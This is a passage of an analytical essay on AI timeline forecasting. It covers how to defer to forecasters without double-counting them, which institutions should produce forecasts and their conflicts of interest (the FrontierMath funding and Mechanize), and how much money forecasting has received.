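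Knowing the data and models well matters because a forecast can depend on one number, as Ajeya Cotra's did on the rate of algorithmic progress. A superforecaster who trusted her figure would have been misled too. Access to internal evidence also matters. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic relied on such evidence, and better judgement could not have made up for an outsider's lack of it. Lifland and colleagues then needed a model to turn the report into a date, and used only the runs of their existing one that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress.

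A forecaster's professional standing determines whether people listen, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts fundamentally disagreed about how the cold war was going. They couldn't all be right, so credentials alone didn't show whom to believe.

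Audiences still have reasons to care about a forecaster's standing. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence because people are biased and have conflicts of interest. This caution delays agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. She thinks such caution could be deadly with AI, but expects that loosening scientific norms would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI regulation.

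### What each aim needs

To inform choices, a forecaster needs to know AI and the data well, and increasingly needs some understanding of politics. One recent forecast divided the work between specialists and generalists. Macroscopic Ventures asked a panel of generalist forecasters from the Swift Centre whether governments or companies would deliberately slow AI down. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (2026) that the panel gave a 19% chance of this delaying, by a year or more, the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. Oscar then added the panel's delays to the AI Futures Project's timeline, which assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the median date became seven to nine months later.

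This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of skill, but the result depends on how one joins the forecasts. Oscar assumed that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI would otherwise arrive early or late, but a government has far more time to act if AI is due in 2035 than in 2027, so the delay is probably longer on long timelines than on short ones. Oscar also advises against fully deferring to the panel.

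A newcomer is unlikely to improve on these dates, but knows their own options better than any forecaster. The student choosing between a master's degree and a job can work out that the degree is the better choice only if more than seven years remain, then use someone else's estimate of how likely that is. Many people would gain more from this calculation than from forming their own opinion about the date.

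A forecaster's standing matters most when the purpose is to persuade people. Brundage thought it was useful in the early years of timeline research to encourage AI experts to state their views publicly, because campaigners had few credible people to quote. A stranger's forecast does almost nothing to fill that gap. Someone without standing can still explain the experts' work clearly or demonstrate what current AI can do. They can also slowly earn standing by making accurate predictions, since scientists, Cotra thinks, come to agree partly by seeing whose predictions turn out to be right.

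People who forecast to learn how AI progress works can benefit without discovering anything new. A student who changes the rate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model will see the forecast date move by a decade or more, and will understand why forecasters argue about that rate. Finding out what the rate is takes data and technical knowledge. So a beginner gets most of the personal benefit, but can't expect researchers to learn much from the exercise.

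Making views testable needs the least expertise. Anyone can write down a dated prediction with a probability, though it takes some skill to word it so that people can later agree on whether it came true. Once the result is in, the forecaster's credentials don't matter. The newsletter readers who forecast AI's progress in 2025, for example, predicted the results on several benchmarks well. Outsiders' predictions are also needed to tell whether specialists do any better.

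If the aim is to train forecasters, inexperience is no objection, since gaining experience is the point.

The table's last column is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Aim | Skill it needs most | What someone without that skill can still do | How much of the reason is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing choices | Knowledge of AI; data and models; for slowdowns, political forecasting | Work out at what date their own choice would change | Little for the forecast, most for the decision |
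| Persuading people | Standing | Explain experts' work, demonstrate current AI | Little for a forecast of their own |
| Learning how progress works | Knowledge of AI; data and models | Study and adjust existing models | Most for the learner, little for the field |
| Making views testable | Skill with probabilities | Make dated predictions that others can score | Most |
| Training and finding people | None at the start | Practise on questions that resolve within months | Nearly all |

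Brundage's qualification is therefore right about new forecasts meant to guide or persuade other people. It applies much less to someone who forecasts to learn or to test their own views, provided they don't present the result as research.

### Borrowing a view without counting it twice

Most people who need a timeline have to take at least part of it from someone else. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) makes a useful distinction for doing this, between independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs. An independent impression is what a person would believe if they ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy those people seem. It can include other people's arguments, if the person finds the arguments themselves convincing. An all-things-considered belief also takes other people's conclusions into account.

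Suppose someone works through the arguments and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 70%, then learns that several better-informed people put it at 30%. Their independent impression is still 70%, but their all-things-considered belief might be 45%. Aird advises acting on the 45% but feeling free to report the 70%, saying which it is. If everyone reported only blended figures, each person would adjust towards numbers that already included everyone else's. The distinction predates Aird's essay, and *Independent impression*, an entry in an online wiki, traces the revival of interest in it to posts by Katja Grace in around 2017.

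Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people weren't making this distinction. They asked one another for timelines and treated the answers as independent, even though all the knowledge might have come from about ten people. This could make a community overconfident, or lead groups of friends to converge on a date for no good reason.

Some arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, and ten acquaintances each tell them the chance is 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A reader of Clarke's post cited a rule that people with no evidence of their own should multiply their odds by the other person's odds.

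| Where the ten acquaintances got their figure | Combined odds | Probability to believe |
|---|---|---|
| All from one expert | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| From three separate sources | 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Each from separate evidence | 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 | 98% |

The rule is crude because it assumes each source also started out undecided. Few people do this calculation in their heads, but anyone who becomes more confident each time they hear a figure repeated is making the same mistake.

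Another reader of Clarke's post had a real example from 2018, when more than a dozen people told this reader that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. Asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The reader questioned a couple of those people and learned that they had heard it from others, and that the claim came originally from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, but the people repeating his forecast had added nothing to it.

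People can defer to someone without noticing. If a friend says AGI is ten years away and gives a technical reason, a listener may think the reason persuaded them when it was really their trust in the friend. The friend may also have heard only the arguments for one side. People can also make the opposite mistake and expect AGI sooner because a sceptic they dislike doubts it. One commenter thought AI safety researchers might be doing this with Gary Marcus.

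For *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), Clarke and McCaffary surveyed 91 users of two online forums where people often discuss AI risk. The October 2022 survey asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

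These five forecasters' views were not all independent. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra's model still used too low a rate of algorithmic progress at the time, so respondents who adopted her date also adopted that error. Checking her date against Karnofsky's view might not have revealed it.

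Respondents chose whether to take part, so the survey may not represent even the forums' users. Clarke was surprised by how many said they relied on their own view, and wondered whether people with their own views had been keener to respond because it is "cool" to have them. The line between having your own view and adopting someone else's is also vague. One reader said that even when they thought they had their own view, it was strongly influenced by the dates Cotra and Kokotajlo had given.

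The evidence since then is more anecdotal, but it suggests that the problem remains. In 2026 a reader of Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* complained that the AI Futures Project's modelling was still limited to "a handful of thinkers". The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects substantial errors in articles by *The Guardian* and others about its forecasts. Someone who read several of these articles got an inaccurate account of only one group's views. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's November report, so their agreement also came largely from one source.

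### When should a newcomer form their own view?

A commenter on Aird's essay *Independent impressions* argued that people should act on their independent impressions, so that the community's careers and projects are spread across many possible futures instead of all being based on the most popular forecast. Aird replied that it would be very inefficient for everyone to form well-informed views on every topic that affects their career, especially as people specialise.

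Aird's reply is stronger on timelines. A community needs people preparing for different dates, but it can get that variety by matching people to the dates they are best placed to help with, as Forethought recommends. A student doesn't have to spend months becoming convinced of a particular date, such as 2045, before preparing for it.

Deferring to forecasters is usually the better choice for someone who has to decide soon, has no special evidence, and would act the same way under most of the available forecasts. They should look for forecasters who rely on different evidence, such as a trend in benchmarks and a survey of economists, and check what each forecaster's date refers to and how they reached it.

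Forming an independent view is worthwhile for people who plan to work on AI strategy or advise others about it, and for people with evidence that the well-known forecasters haven't seen. An engineer who has measured how much AI speeds up their own team has something to add, as does a civil servant who knows how long a particular law would take.

Some options fall between these two. Clarke gives the example of someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model, gets a median of 2030, and says that they haven't checked all the model's assumptions. The forecast is only partly independent, but a listener knows that the numbers are the person's own and the model is Cotra's. Similarly, the commenter on *Broad timelines* who favoured planning for an early date said that deferring to other experts didn't lengthen their own forecast by much, so a listener who gives those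 experts more weight can adjust the forecast accordingly.

### Do forecasting and problem-solving need different people?

Even a capable forecaster might do more good by working on something else. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities about AI, including whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and by 2100. In *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, Emrik (2022) worried that the money would draw people away from looking for solutions. AI alignment was a young field with no authority that could reliably tell people what to work on, so Emrik thought it important that researchers follow their own judgement, which a large prize for one kind of work could interfere with.

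Emrik also thought that forecasting and problem-solving require different habits. Forecasters have to be reliable because other people use their forecasts to make important decisions, and the efficient way to be reliable is to read widely and weigh existing arguments. Problem-solvers look for something that doesn't exist yet, and can accept being wrong many times in order to be very right once. Since many researchers can search in parallel and everyone benefits from a solution, a field can tolerate a high rate of failure. Someone could even predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it any safer.

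Emrik applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a whole system can gain from an improvement to one part. If a research community spends 10% of its time on forecasting and could do that part instantly, it would get the same work done in 90% of the time, a speedup of about 11%. But this analogy underestimates forecasting, because Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one part leaves the rest of the work unchanged, and a good forecast may change what people do with the other 90% of their time. The analogy works only if forecasts rarely do this. Emrik suspected that they rarely change choices between alignment strategies, which may depend more on whether a strategy is technically plausible.

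Finally, Emrik argued that people learn more about forecasting from direct work than they learn about direct work from forecasting. Someone who spends a year on an alignment problem finds out how hard it is and whether their approach still looks promising. METR's influential report on Anthropic gives this some support, since it came from evaluating an AI company. But METR's evaluators were trying to measure the pace of progress, so the example doesn't separate forecasting from direct work as clearly as Emrik did.

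The forecaster Misha Yagudin replied that information was worth a lot to the Future Fund in particular. If the fund learned that the risk from AI was very high, it might decide to fund almost nothing else. Nuño Sempere disagreed that forecasting is a poorly targeted way to improve the world. He sees it as a way to improve one's models of the world, since the probabilities help to weed out inaccurate ones. He thought the previous month's forecasts of nuclear risk had been useful and had affected some decisions. He agreed that direct work matters more once someone knows that AI is the top priority, but said they have to establish that first.

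Later the same day, Emrik partly disagreed with "yesterday-me" about how important the arguments were, writing that the facts of a particular case would probably outweigh them. Emrik had deliberately collected only arguments against forecasting, and admitted to having no idea how to do it well, so the description of forecasters was something of a caricature. Emrik's remaining claim was that more forecasting is wasteful if someone's estimates already favour direct work and no likely evidence would change that. The Future Fund might not have been in that position, and if it wasn't, Emrik thought it should probably prioritise forecasting.

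This restates the value-of-information rule and is the part of the essay most worth keeping. The prize settled nothing, because FTX went bankrupt six days after Emrik's post and the fund collapsed with it.

### The case for amateurs

Some people defend amateur forecasting as a way to find people who will go on to do other useful work. In a discussion of whether charities should keep funding forecasting, one commenter argued that a large forecasting budget might be worth the money even if its only result were to identify good people. The commenter listed several successful forecasters who went on to influential work, including Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Joel Becker, the former Manifold trader, who worked on METR's studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Another was Peter Wildeford, who started the research organisation Rethink Priorities and later moved to the Institute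 for AI Policy and Strategy.

A sceptic asked whether forecasting had given these people opportunities they would otherwise have lacked, and guessed that the list just showed that able people do well. Suppose 1,000 people take up forecasting, and 50 of them already have excellent judgement. Even if nobody learns anything from practice, those 50 will take most of the top places on the leaderboard, and many will later succeed at other work. A list of only the winners would look much like the commenter's.

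The list also leaves out top forecasters who did nothing notable afterwards, and people who did equally influential work without entering a tournament. It isn't clear that Wildeford's forecasting came before Rethink Priorities.

Forecasting could help someone's career by making their existing ability visible, even if it doesn't improve their judgement. The lawyer who wrote about robot production for Epoch AI said in the same discussion that they could never have got the work without their Metaculus record. The sceptic replied that using a forecasting record to get forecasting work isn't success in another field. The lawyer answered that the report was mostly research and data collection. They also said that Bridgewater, an investment firm, reportedly uses a Metaculus contest to contact top contestants, including students from universities where it would not usually recruit. Some top students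 had received internships, but the lawyer didn't know whether their forecasts were the reason.

None of these cases shows that forecasting practice improves judgement in other work. To test that, someone could randomly assign half of a group of similar applicants to a year of forecasting practice, then compare how well both halves did in later jobs unrelated to forecasting. The other half should spend the year on direct work, since most of the applicants would be giving that up to practise forecasting.

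Brundage said that one of the things that would change his mind is seeing examples of timeline work being a good stepping stone to other valuable work. Becker's move to METR seems to be the closest example, because measuring how AI affects programmers is valuable even to someone who never makes a forecast. But Becker became known on Manifold, where people trade on all kinds of questions, so his career is weak evidence about timeline work in particular.

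## Should AI companies, funders, governments or independent groups do the work?

Forecasters need someone to pay for their work, and their employer often controls what evidence they see and how much of it they can publish. The table compares four kinds of institution that produce or pay for forecasts. Its entries are rough judgements, and individual organisations vary a lot.

| | Access to unpublished information | Incentive to shade the forecast | Skill | Openness about methods | Do decision-makers listen? |
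|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Best | Strong, because investors and regulators react to it | High on AI, unproven on long-range dates | Low | Yes, but with suspicion |
| Funders | Some, through the people they fund | Moderate, because past grants rest on past forecasts | Varies | Varies | Grant applicants do, perhaps too much |
| Independent groups | Only what companies agree to share | Moderate, because they need donors and clients | High in measurement and modelling | High, except in private consulting | Increasingly |
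| Governments | Can demand it | Moderate, because a forecast can embarrass existing policy | Low in-house | Low where they classify the work | Most of all |

### AI companies

AI companies can test models before releasing them and measure how much those models help their own researchers. Outsiders badly need the second kind of evidence. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for the arrival of an automated coder ranged from autumn 2027 to spring 2030, depending on how much AI was already speeding up programmers.

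In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have a research assistant as capable as an intern by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

The Information called this forecast a "very specific prediction" and attributed it to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) treated it as a goal. Altman himself used the word "plausible", which makes the forecast impossible to score, because a plausible event may or may not happen.

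On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

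OpenAI's claim is still probably about right. METR's November report put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, though that is for a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers. One of OpenAI's own figures is less convincing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. A company could raise that number by running more agents, whether or not their work was useful.

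The second target isn't due until March 2028, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress. The date looked early when Altman gave it. About two months later, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a less demanding milestone, was late 2029. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. These independent forecasters now give an earlier date than OpenAI did, which is some evidence that OpenAI's staff knew something useful in 2025.

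They also had reasons to name an early date. In the same livestream, Altman described plans for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, which investors are more likely to finance if they expect AI to do valuable work soon. On the same day, OpenAI completed its change to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*).

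A reader can't correct for this just by adding a year or two. Company leaders have been slightly too optimistic over short periods, but a company that fears regulation might prefer to make AGI sound distant. Altman also called the two targets the "core thrust of our research program", so they describe OpenAI's plans as well as its beliefs. A company can make such a forecast come true by moving staff and computing power to the project.

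### Funders

A funder knows which decision it faces, so it can ask for the forecast it needs. Open Philanthropy needed to know how urgently to spend on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, built a 2020 model of when AGI might arrive. Outsiders could update the model's inputs, as John Crox did in 2023.

A funder's own model may still get too little criticism. People who want grants have a reason not to embarrass the funder, and others may assume that a large foundation has already checked the numbers. In the October 2022 survey about deference, two of the five outside forecasters respondents named most often, Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, worked at Open Philanthropy.

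Many people criticised Cotra's model, but they paid too little attention to its most important mistake, its estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. One critic suspected that unconscious social pressure had shaped her forecast date, and thought several Open Philanthropy reports had similar problems. One of them, by Joe Carlsmith, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at only 5%. Carlsmith and Cotra both later revised their estimates in the same direction as opinion around them. The critic also thought it was fairer to criticise work done at a major funder than independent work.

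The revisions are weak evidence of social pressure, because two careful people would also have changed their views along with general opinion if it was changing for good reasons. But the critic's standard is sensible, because when a foundation uses a forecast to allocate large sums, a mistake does more harm than it would in a blog post, and fewer of the people who notice it can safely complain.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since commissioned research from others. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute says the institute has completed work meant to directly inform Coefficient Giving's grants. Coefficient Giving also pays for measurement. In March 2026 it gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

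A funder probably finds it easier to reject a forecast that its own staff didn't write. But an outside group that gets most of its income from that funder may not be much freer than an employee.

### Who pays for independent forecasts?

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. It lists gifts of at least $70,000. The listed amounts totaled about $50 million by October 2026, and Coefficient Giving had provided $47.8 million of that, or roughly 96%. Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's contribution came in a single grant that month.

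Epoch has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it evaluates. It says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner, and charges at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise companies. Epoch holds part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares because, it says, they would give it more to spend in scenarios where its work matters most. That is a reasonable hedge, but Epoch also gains when investors become more excited about AI.

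#### FrontierMath

Epoch's most serious conflict of interest involved FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the people who worked on the benchmark hadn't known about the funding either. The Decoder reports, citing the post, that more than 60 mathematicians helped write problems and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. According to Fortune (2025), Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

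In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch conceded most of the criticism. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 still in preparation. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

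However, the contract had not stopped Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more systematic and transparent with them, and promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part.

This mattered for timelines because forecasters used o3's score. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, for example, used it when they raised their forecasts. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, the score would have exaggerated the model's ability. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them, and AI's later scores on FrontierMath make o3's jump less surprising. But in December 2024, a forecaster who didn't know about OpenAI's access had no reason to ask whether o3 had been trained on the problems.

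#### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues from Epoch, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. On its website, the company put its potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total of the world's wages. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to leading AI companies, which use them to train models.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes another critic, who thought the launch almost confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on more capable AI.

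Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied to similar criticism on a forum. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He added that Epoch's staff held a range of views, and that he tried to make its work useful to people who disagreed with him. *AI 2027*, for example, relies heavily on Epoch's research, although Sevilla doesn't share its outlook. He personally favours faster AI development, partly because the benefits could come soon enough to help his older relatives.

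Some donors may have expected something else, since Epoch had raised money and recruited staff on a forum where many readers worry about AI risk. One commenter asked whether a group should offer to return unspent donations if its views later change, but thought it was a good reply that Epoch's donors had received the forecasts and data they paid for. That reply is stronger for measurements than for forecasts, which depend more on the forecaster's judgement. A figure for computing power is equally useful to someone who wants to slow AI down and someone who wants to speed it up.

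Mechanize's founders don't seem to have shortened their timelines to suit their business. In 2025 Barnett expected AI to be able to do any computer-based job within 10 to 20 years, while Besiroglu and Erdil expected it to take 20 to 30, The Decoder reported. Those timelines were longer than many other specialists' and hardly helped to sell automation. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind and still has a much longer timeline than the company's chief executive. Knowing who pays a forecaster therefore isn't enough to tell whether a forecast is biased.

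Career prospects may be a bigger problem than current funding. In August 2026, Google was reportedly discussing a $1.5 billion deal for Mechanize's technology and staff (SiliconANGLE, *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal*, 2026). Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind that month, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly did too (IT之家, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026). A forecaster at an independent group who hopes for a similar offer has some reason not to annoy AI companies.

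The field is also small enough for people to have several roles. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, lists Nat Friedman and Dwarkesh Patel among Mechanize's investors. Friedman paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, and Patel hosted the November 2026 debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Someone who uses Patel's interviews to choose a timeline would want to know about these ties, though they don't discredit either man's work.

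Independent groups don't always publish their work either. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says it has advised senior US national security officials and informed AI companies' safety policies, but can't publish many of the details. Other forecasters can't check or learn from the unpublished work.

### Governments

Governments can require companies to hand over information. For example, California and New York have passed laws that make developers of the most advanced models publish or report safety information. Officials are also more likely to act on a forecast from their own government than on one from a website. But governments do little timeline forecasting themselves.

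The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to do some. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, told the secretary of defence to set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Its duties include:

- analysing the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
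- assessing how adversaries might pursue AGI
- writing a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist today, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the joint chiefs of staff are to lead the committee, which must meet at least every three months. It must give Congress a report by 31 January 2027, with a public version of the unclassified part. The law doesn't require a date or a probability, and it doesn't reserve a seat for an outside forecaster.

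Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up or convened the committee, though the law doesn't require it to announce either. They point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its very senior members could also delegate the work to junior staff, who might write a report that merely satisfies the legal requirement. Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon in March for a briefing on its plans, which Basumallik and colleagues consider encouraging.

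The Pentagon has struggled to staff AI work before. By February 2026, its office for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

Government deadlines are also long compared with the pace of AI progress. The same defence act gives another Pentagon team until January 2028, two years after the act became law, to finish assessing the major AI systems the department uses. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about a hundredfold over those two years.

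Governments have their own reasons to prefer some forecasts to others. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official whose forecast implied that the Pentagon should slow down would contradict him.

The White House has chosen to work closely with the AI companies. On 29 September 2026 it announced an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence", and the vice president praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new task force is to carry out the accord with six leading AI developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) adds that the companies may be allowed to set up their own body for safety and security standards. The task force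 had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This close relationship could give officials better information about unreleased models, but it could also make them reluctant to publish a forecast the companies dislike.

Britain has put more effort into measurement. The government's AI Security Institute employs technical staff who test leading models, sometimes before release. Forecasters can use its results, though the institute concentrates on what AI can do now rather than on when AGI will arrive.

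The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, summarises existing research for officials who might distrust a forecast from one company or government. Its first full edition, in January 2025, said that AI's abilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. Many experts and governments could accept this statement because it is so broad, but it would not help a minister choose between a law that takes four years and a weaker measure now.

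Governments also buy the expertise they lack. Epoch lists the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the EU AI Office among its clients. For most governments this is probably better than building a forecasting team from nothing, provided they employ someone who can tell a good forecast from a bad one.

### Combining their strengths

The most useful arrangement so far has been for an AI company to show its private data to an independent group. METR's study of Anthropic changed several prominent forecasts within weeks, even though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. A government institute with security clearance could read the redacted parts and say publicly whether METR's conclusions fairly reflect them. Contracts should also let the independent group name its sponsor from the start. Epoch's FrontierMath contract did not allow this.

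Companies could make their forecasts easier to trust by letting an outside group grade them. In October 2025, OpenAI could have given a probability that its research intern would exist by September 2026, and asked such a group to choose the test tasks and judge the result. If OpenAI had said 80% and a panel of experts 40%, success would have favoured OpenAI's judgement over the panel's by two to one. Five such results, if independent, would favour it by 32 to one, and investors and officials would know how seriously to take the March 2028 date.

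The Forecasting Research Institute is already trying to identify the best AI forecasters on its expert panel. Its chief executive has been surprised that so few of the experts it recruits from industry and policy expect AI to transform society as soon as AI companies' leaders do. The institute plans to recruit more people who expect such early change, because its panel can't properly test that view with so few of them.

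Funders could also pay two teams that disagree to work from the same data. Each would publish a forecast and say which results over the next year would change its mind. A team led by someone with Erdil's views might concentrate on whether AI improves without more computing power, the main point on which he and Kokotajlo differ. In 2020, a second team might have noticed that Cotra's date depended heavily on one study and persuaded Open Philanthropy to plan for a wider range, though it wouldn't have found the true rate of algorithmic progress because the data didn't exist yet.

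Readers also need to know who pays for a forecast. Epoch's list of donors and clients is a good model, although it doesn't say how much each client paid. Forecasting groups could also disclose their staff's investments in AI companies, and say when a forecaster is negotiating for a job at one.

The Pentagon's steering committee would be a good place to try several of these ideas together. It will exist until 31 December 2027, eleven months after its report is due, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to make sure it doesn't waste that time. The committee could commission two teams with opposing views, give both access to what AI companies tell the Pentagon in confidence, and publish the forecasts with as much of the reasoning as secrecy allows.

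## What has forecasting cost, and what has it changed?

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, one of the most successful amateur forecasters, urged donors to stop paying for forecasting. He had been the top-ranked trader on Manifold for about a year and had won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he wrote that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, but that it had achieved too little to justify the cost.

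Abramovitch was writing mainly for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. By his estimate, the movement's donors had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and thousands of person-years had gone into it. He thought that was enough to expect visible results. Animal welfare groups can point to hundreds of millions of hens that no longer live in cages, and one malaria charity to about 200,000 lives saved. But he saw very little evidence that forecasts had led to better decisions.

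Abramovitch suspected that the money kept coming because forecasting had become part of the movement's culture. Forecasting is also fun, because forecasters get to be right when others are wrong, and someone who moves a market's estimate from 57% to 53% can feel they have improved the world's knowledge. Abramovitch enjoys board games too, but doesn't claim that they help anyone. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US similarly complained that people are drawn to timelines partly because discussing them feels like a game.

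If people forecast as a game, the value of the time they spend is hard to estimate. At $100,000 each, a thousand person-years would be worth $100 million, as much as all the grants. But little is lost if an evening on Manifold replaces a board game rather than useful work.

### Where the money went

The $100 million figure is rough, because Abramovitch based it on totals he had seen in Coefficient Giving's spreadsheets and had not added up every grant. He also accepted a correction to one of his examples. He had written that the Swift Centre received millions of dollars to study and teach forecasting, but one of its staff replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from organisations that wanted help with their own decisions.

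The same staff member agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, and thought most of it had wrongly gone to platforms and research. They thought donors had never paid for the most useful part, which is helping institutions use forecasts.

Another commenter reported that Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund gave away $15.9 million in 2025. The fund had closed by the time Abramovitch published his essay. Coefficient Giving says that the fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, but that "key forecasting grants" continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Abramovitch did not expect these grants to fall below $5 million in 2026 or 2027. A reader who broadly agreed with him thought the grants would now be more useful, since they would presumably have to meet the same standard as the other grants in each fund.

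Most of this dispute is about general forecasting, not AI timelines. The Forecasting Fund paid for platforms, software, research on methods, tournaments and efforts to get more people to use forecasts. According to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute*, the institute received $10.08 million over three years from February 2025 to improve the science of forecasting and make it more relevant to policy. Open Philanthropy's *Sage Software Tools for Forecasting* describes a $550,000 grant for tools such as Fatebook, which people use to record predictions.

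Most money for timeline research has come from other sources. Open Philanthropy's budget for AI risk provided $1.07 million over two years for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). In September 2025 the AI Futures Project (2025) announced $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors. Epoch AI (2026) raised more than $10 million in 2025, mostly for measurements that forecasters use.

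| Recipient or fund | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, all grants in 2025 | $15.9 million | General forecasting |
| Forecasting Research Institute, general support | $10.08 million over three years | General forecasting |
| Sage, software tools | $0.55 million | General forecasting |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI expert panel | $1.07 million over two years | Timeline research |
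| AI Futures Project, 2025 | $4.49 million | Timeline research |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | More than $10 million | Measuring AI progress, with some forecasting |

Timeline research received about $5 million in 2025 if we count only the expert panel and the AI Futures Project, and about $15 million if we add Epoch. Including METR's budget would raise the total further. One commenter on Abramovitch's essay guessed that forecasting received about $10 million a year of the money available for AI safety and similar causes, but reached that figure only by including projects such as *AI 2027* and METR.

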